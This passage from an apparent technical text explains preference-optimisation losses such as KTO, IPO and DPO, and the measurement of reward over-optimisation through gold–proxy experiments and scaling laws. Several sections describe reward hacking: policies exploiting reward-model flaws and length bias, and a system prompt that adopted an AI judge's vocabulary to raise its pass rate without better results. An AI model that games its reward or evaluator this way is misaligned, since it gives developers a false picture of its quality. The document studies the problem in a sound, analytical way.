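Chatbot users often rate a single answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which gives developers labels but no preference pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues designed KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) in 2024 to train on such labels. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that the method draws on prospect theory, a psychological account in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

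Let a(y) = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) be the change in a response's log-probability, and let z₀ be the reference point. The loss is

- 1 − σ( β(a(y) − z₀) ) for a good response;
- 1 − σ( β(z₀ − a(y)) ) for a bad response.

Separate weights on the two terms can compensate for having more labels of one kind. The reference point is an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, computed from the current batch and held fixed when taking the gradient. The KL divergence is the average of a(y) over the policy's own responses, so a good response must gain more probability than the policy's typical response before its loss drops below one half.

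KTO's gradient approaches zero at both extremes. With u = β(a(y) − z₀), the slope of the loss for a good response is −σ(u)σ(−u), which is −0.25 at u = 0 and about −0.007 at both u = 5 and u = −5. DPO's slope is also about −0.007 at z = 5, but it is −0.99 at z = −5. A good response that has become very unlikely therefore has almost no effect on KTO training. This protects the policy from mislabelled examples, but it may also leave real mistakes uncorrected.

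KTO sets no finite target for a(y), even when raters disagree. If a share q of raters marks a response as good and both kinds of label have equal weight, the expected loss for a fixed z₀ is

q + (1 − 2q)σ(u).

This falls steadily as u grows if q is above one half, and rises if q is below it. The loss therefore pushes u up without limit for a response that 55% of raters like, just as it does for one that everyone likes, whereas DPO's loss for a 55% preference reaches its minimum at a finite margin.

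Unlike pairwise losses, KTO's loss depends on the level of each probability. In an earlier example, the preferred response became e¹⁰ times less likely and the rejected one e¹⁵ times less likely, and IPO's loss with β = 0.1 was zero. With the same β and z₀ = 0, KTO's combined loss for the two responses is 0.91. It would be lower, at 0.88, if the preferred response had become e^2.5 times more likely and the rejected one e^2.5 times less likely, even though the margin would be the same.

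KTO suits data in which good and bad responses belong to different prompts. *Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts via Multimodal RLHF Preference Alignment* (2026) applies KTO to historical documents and describes it as suitable when undesirable responses are noisy, sparse or incompletely paired. But without pairs, differences in raters' leniency and question difficulty don't cancel out. Developers can also train with KTO on comparisons by marking every preferred response as good and every rejected one as bad, but this adds false information. For example, the better of two poor tax answers is labelled good, although the rater only said it was better than the other.

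### Regression on numerical scores

If numerical scores are available, the policy can fit a target for each response. The quantile method of Matrenok and colleagues does this with a squared loss. Let q(y) now be the share of the reference policy's responses that score below y. With q(y) as the reward, Z is known, and the optimal policy satisfies

a(y) = q(y)/β − log Z.

Training minimises the squared error in this equation for one response at a time. With β = 0.1, the target is for the best response to become 10 times more likely and a median response about 15 times less likely. Only responses above the 77th percentile should gain probability. As in IPO, the gradient reverses once a response passes its target, but here the target fixes the probability of each response, not just the gap between two responses.

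If people always prefer the response with the higher score, q(y) is y's average win rate against the reference policy. IPO with μ equal to the reference policy then has the same optimum as the quantile method. The regression avoids the noise of single comparisons, but developers have to score a sample of the reference policy's responses to each prompt to estimate the quantiles. Any systematic error in the scores also carries over to the trained policy.

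### Loss curvature and data coverage

Agarwal and colleagues study when a low loss on preference data implies a good policy. Their benchmark is a policy π* that minimises the expected loss for every pair at once. If the expected loss of the trained policy π exceeds that of π* by δ, they prove that, on average over prompts,

KL(π* ‖ π) ≤ √(δ/c) + √(Cδ/c) + ½e^R · Cδ/c.

Here c is the *curvature* of the loss, which measures how sharply it bends around its minimum. When a loss is almost flat, policies far from the optimum can have nearly the same loss as the optimum. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, while the logistic loss flattens exponentially as the margin grows. R bounds the size of the margins.

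C measures *coverage*, or how much larger the policy's errors can be on responses sampled from π* than on those in the dataset. It is at most 20 if no response is more than 20 times as likely under π* as in the data. Because C and c enter the bound as a ratio, poor coverage can cancel the benefit of a well-curved loss.

The theorem is a reason to prefer the squared loss only if that loss's benchmark policy exists and is worth approaching. For the logistic loss, π* exists if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. For the squared loss, it exists only if the amounts by which preference probabilities exceed 50% add up along a chain. If 80% of raters prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, then 110% would have to prefer A to C, so no policy can serve as the benchmark. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this model of preferences is less realistic than Bradley–Terry. The size of the bound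 also means little in practice, because the bound requires every log-probability to lie within R/4 of zero, and a summary with a log-probability of −50 already makes R at least 200.

The experiments tested the prediction on summaries of Reddit posts, using a T5 model with 770 million parameters. They compared the logistic and squared losses, each with and without the reference policy, at β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Training ran for 20,000 steps, with 32 comparisons per step. Gemini 1.0 Ultra then compared the resulting summaries with those of the starting model.

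Both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate at first. The logistic versions peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the squared versions stayed close to their peak. The log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses fell under both losses, but much further under the logistic one. At the end of training, the average margin was 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO, and the curvature at those margins was 0.00066 and 2.0 respectively. Including the reference policy consistently helped the squared loss but made little difference to the logistic loss before the collapse.

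This is good evidence that DPO can fail in long training runs where IPO does not, but it doesn't show that curvature is the cause. The squared loss also limits the margin, which could prevent the collapse by itself. A hinge loss could help separate the two explanations, because it limits the margin but has no curvature on either side of its corner. The judge's instructions may also have widened the difference. They described a rater who prefers "very short and high quality summaries", so a policy that drifted towards longer summaries would have lost partly because of their length.

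### Comparisons between losses

Tang and colleagues compared six losses, including those of DPO, IPO and SLiC, and found none clearly better than the rest. As scored by an 11-billion-parameter preference model, all six reached a similar peak quality at a similar KL divergence. The squared loss and a truncated version of it peaked at β of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. In a separate test, in which PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries, the choice of β again mattered more than the choice of loss. Agarwal and colleagues tried no β above 1, so they may have missed good settings for the logistic loss, although it did best at 0.1 in their runs.

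Deng and colleagues compared the methods on UltraFeedback prompts and reported tuning each one thoroughly. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

| Method | Llama-3-8B base | Llama-3-8B Instruct | Mistral-7B base | Mistral-7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 40.3 | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SLiC | 12.3 | 26.9 | 10.9 | 24.1 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 35.6 | 11.8 | 20.3 |
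| KTO | 14.2 | 33.1 | 13.1 | 24.5 |
| SimPO | 22.0 | 44.7 | 21.5 | 32.1 |

DPO beat IPO on all four models, which seems to contradict Agarwal and colleagues. But Agarwal and colleagues' DPO policy also did well early on and failed only with further training, whereas Deng and colleagues report the best result they could achieve with each method. A finite target helps a developer less if they tune carefully and stop training in time. SimPO's lead shows that a loss can do well on this benchmark without a finite target or a reference policy.

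KTO scored 2.0 to 7.2 points lower than DPO. The data came in pairs, so this comparison measures what KTO loses by ignoring the pairing, not how well it works on the unpaired feedback it was designed for.

Newer comparisons do not tune every loss equally. *ξ-DPO* (2026) lists three settings each for DPO and KTO, four for IPO and 24 combinations for SimPO. *GAW-PO* trains all its baselines for one epoch using the recipe for OLMo 3 7B, an open model. It sets β to 0.1 for both DPO and IPO because the IPO paper gives no recipe for language models. The shared value regularises IPO more strongly than DPO, as in Rho's comparison. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence, as Tang and colleagues do, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how each loss uses β.

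## Over-optimisation of a learned reward: definition and measurement

Training raises a *proxy reward*, usually the score from a learned reward model, but developers care about the *gold reward*, the measure that stands for true quality. *Over-optimisation* occurs when further optimisation raises the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, tests for this by comparing two successive policies. The test is met if the later policy has a higher average proxy reward and a lower average gold reward. It requires a measure of quality that training doesn't use, but it doesn't require a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues also found over-optimisation in direct alignment methods, which train without one.

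A flawed proxy does not always lead to over-optimisation. For example, a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount does no harm. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four ways the gold reward can respond to stronger optimisation: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They study best-of-N sampling, in which the proxy picks one of N responses and a larger N means stronger optimisation. They state that no other pattern is possible for this method. That is true if gold reward, as a function of proxy score, changes direction at most once. If it changes direction more than once, gold reward can also change direction more than once as N increases.

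### Overfitting and reward hacking

A reward model *overfits* when it fits its training comparisons better but held-out comparisons worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that overfitting follows the same logic as over-optimisation, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy. But a reward model can predict held-out comparisons well and still be a poor target for optimisation.

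Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the reward model wrongly score it above all unflawed responses, and the model ranks all other responses perfectly. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain a flawed response, so the model's held-out accuracy is about 99.8%. In best-of-10 sampling, the candidates include a flawed response only 1% of the time, and the gold reward is much higher than for a single sample. In best-of-5,000 sampling, they include one 99% of the time, and the reward model selects it. Held-out accuracy barely reflects this failure because random pairs rarely contain the high-scoring flawed responses that heavy optimisation selects.

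Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, observed the same gap in real reward models. They trained ten from the same 8-billion-parameter model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies. A proxy's accuracy on test comparisons only loosely predicted how much gold reward a policy gained by optimising that proxy. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO, and proxies with similar accuracy could lead to very different gains.

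*Reward hacking* means exploiting a flaw in the reward. The term describes how a high score came about, whereas over-optimisation describes a trend in two averages. Many researchers nevertheless treat the terms as synonyms, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists them among "synonymous or closely related concepts". In a case Wahi describes, a change to a system's prompt raised the pass rate for its explanations, as judged by an AI model, from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. This is reward hacking without over-optimisation, because the measured quality did not fall. An exploit can also be present before any optimisation begins.

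### The gold–proxy design

The most direct way to detect over-optimisation is to have people judge the policy's outputs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers trained several policies against one reward model with different KL penalties, and human labellers compared the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

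Human labels are too expensive for measuring many such curves, since each point requires enough comparisons to estimate a small difference in quality. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost in 2022 by replacing the human labellers with another reward model. Their design has four steps:

1. A large reward model serves as the gold standard. Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT.
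2. The initial policy writes pairs of responses, and the gold model labels the higher-scoring one as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which 10% were held out.
3. Smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learn from these labels.
4. A policy optimises a proxy, and the gold model scores the policy's responses at each stage.

The gold model's scores are not used in the last round of optimisation, so they can show when the proxy stops being a good guide. The scores also cost very little to obtain, which let Gao and colleagues vary one factor at a time. The researchers shifted all scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and used no KL penalty except when studying its effect.

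### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and initial policies. For best-of-N sampling, the divergence has a simple formula. Rank responses by proxy score, and let u be the share of the initial policy's responses that score lower than a given one. For a single sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples its density is N·u^(N−1), and the KL divergence between the two distributions is

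KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

Best-of-8,192 therefore uses about 9.01 − 1.00 = 8.01 nats, the unit of KL divergence when logarithms are natural, and d is about 2.8. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula is only an upper bound in general. For example, if the initial policy always gives the same answer, picking the best of N changes nothing and the true divergence is zero. The formula is most accurate when each response is very unlikely.

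The gain in gold reward followed a different curve for each method:

- best-of-N sampling: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b take different values in the two formulas, but in both, a sets the early gain and b determines how quickly the gain turns into a loss. For best-of-N sampling, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

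Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted well. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They chose the formula for best-of-N sampling using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. The same divergence can therefore mean very different amounts of optimisation for the two methods. The methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

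Random noise in the proxy cannot easily explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Then the expected gold reward of a response rises with its proxy score at the rate

Var(gold) / ( Var(gold) + Var(noise) ).

If the two variances are equal, the gold reward rises by half as much as the proxy reward. The gold reward falls only if the proxy's errors become worse among the highest-scoring responses. Gao and colleagues suspect that this happens mainly because optimisation produces responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

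### Proxy size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, the constants changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted every proxy, and only *b* changed, falling as the proxy grew. Larger proxies therefore made little difference to the early gain but delayed the decline.

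The policy's size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to over-optimise sooner, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with a similar gap between proxy and gold reward. They tested only these two sizes.

More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size predicted the labels hardly better than chance, which gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Repeating the data did not make up for having too little of it. The held-out loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 distinct comparisons. Gao and colleagues did not find a simple formula for how a and b depend on the amount of data.

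Gao and colleagues found no lasting benefit from a KL penalty. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than those trained without one, but the same gold reward. The penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, as stopping early would have done. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with open models and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. In their PPO runs, a KL penalty alone prevented over-optimisation only with a weight of 0.2, which significantly reduced the gold reward. A weight of 0.01 was enough when they trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined the scores cautiously, either by taking the lowest or by subtracting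 a penalty for disagreement from the average. Averaging alone was less reliable, since a large overestimate from one proxy can raise the average. With noisy labels, best-of-N sampling still over-optimised the averaged score.

Collecting new labels during training should also help. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers replace the proxy at k evenly spaced points on the way to distance d, the final gold reward rises by b·d·log k. They did not test this, and they assumed that a and b stay the same for every new proxy. The formula also can't hold for very large k, because the predicted reward would grow without limit.

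### A law for data and divergence together

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, return to the role of data. They ask how much gold reward a policy can gain from M comparisons if its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K. Their answer is that the attainable gain grows in proportion to

√( min{ log M, K } ).

Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit, so increasing only the larger one doesn't help.

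The law comes from a simplified model. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p, and the policy must choose among the relevant ones. The reference policy chooses without any information about rewards. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can gain more than

σ√( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

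One half of the proof concerns the KL divergence. Under the reference policy, a reward x standard deviations above average is rare, with a probability of roughly e^(−x²/2). Moving all of a policy's probability onto an event that had probability q requires a KL divergence of log(1/q) nats, so reaching rewards that high requires about x²/2 nats. A KL divergence of K nats therefore allows a gain of about √(2K) standard deviations, or 4 standard deviations for K = 8. The formal argument uses a general inequality that limits how far the average of any quantity can move for a given KL divergence.

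The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Because the rewards are independent, the comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing an uncompared response gives an average reward. At best, a policy picks the best relevant response among those compared, of which about 2pM are relevant on average. The expected maximum of m normal draws is at most √(2 log m) standard deviations above their mean, which gives the limit. It holds even if the labels are perfect and the policy uses them optimally.

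Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the bound. They compare every pair among about √(2M) responses once, then use the ranking to pick the best of a random group of about e^K relevant responses. Using √(2M) responses instead of the 2M allowed roughly halves the logarithm, so for large budgets the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound. The gain grows at the same order when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model instead of being perfect.

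The theorem describes the peak gold reward but not the decline after it. In the proof, the proxy for each response is its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Such a proxy is right on average for every policy, so the gold reward can't fall while the proxy rises. In this model, exceeding the useful KL budget neither raises nor lowers the gold reward. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured comes from proxies that differ from this expected gold reward.

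Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They had a 4-billion-parameter language model write 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then divided each prompt's responses into 300 pairs. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-N sampling achieved on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. They then fitted the curve a + b·f(M), trying four choices of f.

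For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward (R² = 0.992), compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M but barely distinguish √log M from log M.

The next table compares these two forms for several settings in which Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-N sampling with *exponential tilting*. This method weights the 8,192 responses by exp(r/β), where r is the proxy reward, as in the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. The p-value is from a test of whether the two forms predict equally well.

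| Proxy | Labels | R² for √log M | R² for log M | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noise-free | 0.991 | 0.988 | 1.00 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.71 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 1.00 |
| 4B | Noise-free | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.002 |

With noisy labels, plain log M fits the smallest proxy slightly better. The evidence for the square root comes from the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, where the difference is statistically significant for both methods.

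The forms √log M and log M, where M is the number of comparisons, are hard to tell apart because logarithms grow slowly. Increasing M 500 times, from 600 to 300,000, raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6 and √log M from 2.53 to 3.55, a factor of about 1.4. Over this short range, √log M is almost linear in log M. The choice matters more for extrapolation. If both curves agree at the two ends of this range, another hundredfold increase in data would add 59% of the gain already seen under √log M and 74% under log M. Under either form, additional data becomes less effective as M grows. Doubling √log M from its value at 600 comparisons would take 600⁴, or about 130 billion, comparisons.

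The fits support only the law's claim that the peak grows with M. They do not test the switch between a limit set by data and one set by divergence. Where that switch should occur depends on p, which nobody has measured. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the data would allow a gain of 5.2 standard deviations, so the 8 nats of best-of-8,192 would be the tighter limit. With p = 0.001, the data would allow a gain of only 3.6 standard deviations and would be the tighter limit.

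The proof also assumes that a comparison is informative only about the responses it contains, which is not how a reward model works. In the experiment, all the test prompts were new and none of their responses had appeared in a comparison, so the proxies could succeed only by generalising from features of the text. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of this generalisation. Each increase in M also added new prompts, from two at the smallest size to 1,000 at the largest, so the curve combines the effect of more comparisons with that of more varied ones. In the four prompts they examined, the gold rewards were not normally distributed. The agreement with √log M is therefore an empirical finding that the theorem makes plausible but does not explain.

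### What a synthetic gold model cannot show about people

Quality also rises and then falls when it is measured against known answers, so the pattern is not an artefact of using one reward model to judge another. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 512 answers to each question, a reward model picked one, and quality was measured by whether that answer was correct. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when the reward model chose from 512 answers. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

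Correctness is not the same as human preference, and a gold reward model measures preference only indirectly. Gao and colleagues point out that their design captures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not the one between the labels and what people want. Human labellers may, for example, choose an answer that only looks right. A gold model trained on their choices can learn the same mistake and pass it on to the proxy. As the policy exploits the mistake, both rewards rise, which looks like an improvement in the experiment.

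Gold and proxy models can also share errors because of how they were built. Gao and colleagues, for example, used the GPT-3 architecture for both. If both models make the same mistake, the gold score cannot reveal the proxy's error. The measured peak may then come after people would have started to prefer earlier versions of the policy.

A gold reward model also gives every response a single score, so its preferences contain no cycles and no disagreement between groups of people. Coste and colleagues added random label noise, which imitates inconsistent raters but not raters who want different things.

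*AlpacaFarm* (2023), which describes a system for simulating human feedback with language models, shows that the choice of labeller can affect whether over-optimisation appears and which training method looks better. The study trained policies on comparisons from people, from a varied pool of simulated annotators with added noise, and from GPT-4 with a single prompt. Labeller variability, measured as how often one label differed from the majority of three others, was 35% for people, 43% for the simulated pool and 10% for GPT-4. With people and with the simulated pool, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued. With GPT-4 as both labeller and judge, win rates did not fall, and best-of-1,024 sampling looked much better than PPO. When people judged the responses, PPO beat a fixed baseline 55% of the time, compared with 51% for best-of-N sampling.

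GPT-4 agreed with the human majority slightly more often than a typical human annotator did, so agreement with people does not ensure that a simulated labeller reproduces over-optimisation. The researchers suggest that variable labels make the reward model worse, so the decline starts earlier. Variability cannot be the only cause of over-optimisation, because Gao and colleagues found it with noise-free labels. A developer who used the GPT-4 experiment to decide how long to train would have continued well past the point where people began to like the model's outputs less.

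## Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

DPO, IPO and SLiC train no separate reward model, so they have no proxy score to compare with true quality. Their policies can still get worse as training continues, so the definition of over-optimisation has to change to cover this.

### What takes the place of the proxy

One candidate is the policy's *implicit reward*, which in DPO's derivation is β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Its average over the policy's responses is β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), which rises whenever the policy moves further from the reference, whether or not the responses improve.

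This makes the KL divergence a natural measure of the amount of optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues use it that way in their study of scaling laws, where over-optimisation means that quality falls as the divergence grows. They note that reward hacking is not well defined for these methods.

Over-optimisation may also come from fitting the preference data too closely. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes over-optimisation in DPO as overfitting to the training comparisons, and treats it as a different problem from over-optimising a reward model. However, ordinary overfitting usually appears after several passes over the data, while quality often falls during the first pass, when every comparison is new to the policy. Accuracy on held-out comparisons also does not track quality.

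### Quality against KL divergence

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β and three model sizes, for 63 combinations in total. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. Each model was first trained on example summaries of Reddit posts, then on one pass through 92,000 comparisons of summaries. GPT-4 Turbo compared the policies' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset, in random order. The researchers measured the final policies and four intermediate checkpoints. A win rate from 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the overall shape of the results is more reliable than any single point.

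For all three losses, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Runs with a small β, which allows a large divergence, mostly did best after a quarter of the data and then declined while the divergence kept growing. A quarter of the data is about 180 steps at 128 comparisons per step, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 150. The best of these policies had therefore trained for only about 30 steps at the full learning rate, although quality may have peaked somewhat before or after the checkpoint.

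Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference than the larger models, produced worse summaries and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to decline. Rafailov and colleagues also found the trade-off in Gemma 2 2B, which they trained with DPO and SLiC on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers.

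The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fits these win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the divergence fits about as well as their curve, so the data support a rise and then a fall in win rate but don't show which formula describes it.

### Whether IPO does better at equal divergence

At the same β, IPO policies generally stayed closer to the reference than DPO and SLiC policies, and they were less prone to decline. At 6.9 billion parameters, IPO showed little or no over-optimisation. Azar and colleagues predicted a difference in this direction. However, β also clearly affected the divergence under DPO, as expected in runs that stop long before the margins become very large.

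As noted earlier, the original IPO loss regularises about four times as strongly as DPO at equal β while margins are small. Rafailov and colleagues write the loss as (βh − 1)², which doubles the target margin and so reduces the factor to about two in their runs. IPO's smaller divergence at equal β is therefore partly due to how β is scaled in the two losses.

A fairer test compares quality at the same KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues do not claim that IPO does better on this test, and *Generalized Preference Optimization*, described earlier, found similar peak quality at similar divergence for six losses. IPO's quality also declines if it is trained far enough. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained IPO policies over a wide range of settings, and quality rose and then fell on all four datasets.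 The flat curve at 6.9 billion parameters may only mean that those runs did not go far enough for quality to decline.

These objections do not undermine the finding that IPO controls the divergence better than DPO, at least for the largest model. A developer who sets β badly is less likely to ruin the policy with IPO. However, the evidence does not show that an IPO policy produces better summaries than a DPO policy at the same distance from the reference policy.

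### Accuracy on pairs and the quality of text

Developers often monitor *ranking accuracy*, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between this accuracy and the win rate. For IPO they found a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared within each model size. The training loss predicted the win rate no better than ranking accuracy did.

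Accuracy is measured on the responses in a dataset, and win rate on the responses a policy writes. A policy can rank a pair in the dataset correctly and then write a third response that is worse than both. Tang and colleagues found that policies trained offline ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while policies trained online with the same loss ranked fewer than half correctly but wrote better responses.

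A developer therefore cannot use the validation loss to decide when to stop training. People or a trusted model must evaluate responses from several checkpoints, which removes some of the simplicity that makes direct alignment methods attractive.

### Length

Preference datasets often favour longer responses, and DPO can amplify this bias. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO policies wrote longer and longer responses during training, even after their win rates stopped improving. This looks like reward hacking that exploits length.

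The decline also has causes other than length. Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with and without a length correction in the objective. The correction raised length-adjusted win rates, but both versions over-optimised, and the corrected one did worse when the KL divergence was small.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, also tested a length correction on Anthropic's dialogue data. The correction raised DPO's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses from 81.8% to 83.9% when a reward model was the judge, but lowered it from 71.1% to 58.0% when GPT-4 was the judge.

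To measure how much the policies relied on length, Rafailov and colleagues sampled responses from each policy and fitted

log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = γ|y| + error,

where |y| is the length of the response. Length explained more of the variation for smaller models and for policies closer to the reference. They suggest that when a model has little capacity, or little room to move, it relies more on simple features.

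Part of this relationship would exist even if the policy had no preference for length. The left-hand side is a sum over tokens, and its average over the policy's own responses is a KL divergence, which is never negative. If a policy differs from the reference by 0.1 nats per token, the expected log-ratio is about 4 for a 40-token summary and about 8 for an 80-token summary. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the overall strength of the relationship.

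### Responses that the data leave free

Rafailov and colleagues trace the decline to responses that no comparison includes. They represent each comparison as a row of a matrix, with +1 for the preferred response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for every other possible response. The matrix has far more columns than rows, because every possible response has a column and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 responses of just 20 tokens. Almost every change to the policy therefore leaves the loss on the dataset unchanged.

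Their smallest example has three responses and a dataset in which one rater prefers y₁ to y₂ and another prefers y₂ to y₁. Nobody has compared y₃ with anything. If h is the margin of y₁ over y₂, the total DPO loss is

−log σ(βh) − log σ(−βh),

which is smallest at h = 0. With a uniform reference policy, this only requires y₁ and y₂ to be equally likely. The probability of y₃ can be anything:

| Policy for y₁, y₂, y₃ | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference |
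|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 1.39 | 0.99 |
| 0, 0, 1 (as a limit) | 1.39 | 1.10 |

In the last row the ratio of the first two probabilities is undefined, but policies arbitrarily close to it all have the same loss.

The IPO loss has the same minima, as an earlier example showed. SLiC's hinge loss is even less restrictive. Its total is 2 for every βh between −1 and 1, so it does not make y₁ and y₂ equally likely.

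A single comparison also constrains only a margin, so conflicting labels are not essential. They matter in this example only because they give DPO a finite minimum.

Bad minima can exist without training reaching them. Suppose the policy has a separate logit for each of the three responses and starts at the uniform reference. Each training step raises the logit of y₁ or y₂, lowers the other by the same amount, and leaves the logit of y₃ unchanged. The probability of y₃ then never rises above one third. A language model can behave differently because its responses share parameters, so a step that changes y₁ and y₂ can also change y₃.

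### The disputed three-response experiment

Azar and colleagues report an experiment on the same two conflicting labels, using a policy with three separate logits. They report that the reference policy had no effect under DPO, however strong the regularisation, whereas under IPO the probability of the unobserved response changed gradually with β. This appears to show that IPO protects responses outside the data.

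The printed dataset cannot produce that difference. The third response appears in neither loss, so its logit never receives a gradient, and both losses reach their minimum when the first two responses keep their original ratio. The 2023 preprint and the published version contain the same two comparisons, so both versions have this problem.

One missing comparison could explain the result. The accompanying text discusses a response that never wins. It says that the first and third responses were never compared, but does not say this about the second and third. If the second response had also beaten the third, DPO would push the third response's probability to zero for every β. With a uniform reference, IPO would give it 32% at β = 10, 23% at β = 1 and 0.3% at β = 0.1. This is a conjecture, but it matches the reported behaviour. If it is correct, the experiment shows that IPO limits the penalty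 on a response that has lost a comparison, but still offers no evidence about responses that the data omit.

### A simulation with shared parameters

Rafailov and colleagues used a small recurrent neural network to study how training redistributes probability among responses that share parameters. The network chose one of three actions at each of three steps, giving 27 possible sequences. They trained it first on three example sequences and then on a single comparison between two of them. They repeated this with DPO, IPO and SLiC at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

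All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the comparison, usually concentrating it on a few. The probabilities of both compared sequences often fell. DPO kept much of its probability on the preferred sequence in one run, but repeated runs with the same settings gave quite different results, as we would expect when many policies have equally low loss.

The simulation confirms that IPO does not prevent this movement. It has no measure of quality for the unseen sequences, so it does not show that the movement is harmful. One comparison among 27 sequences is also an extreme case, although real datasets cover a far smaller share of possible responses.

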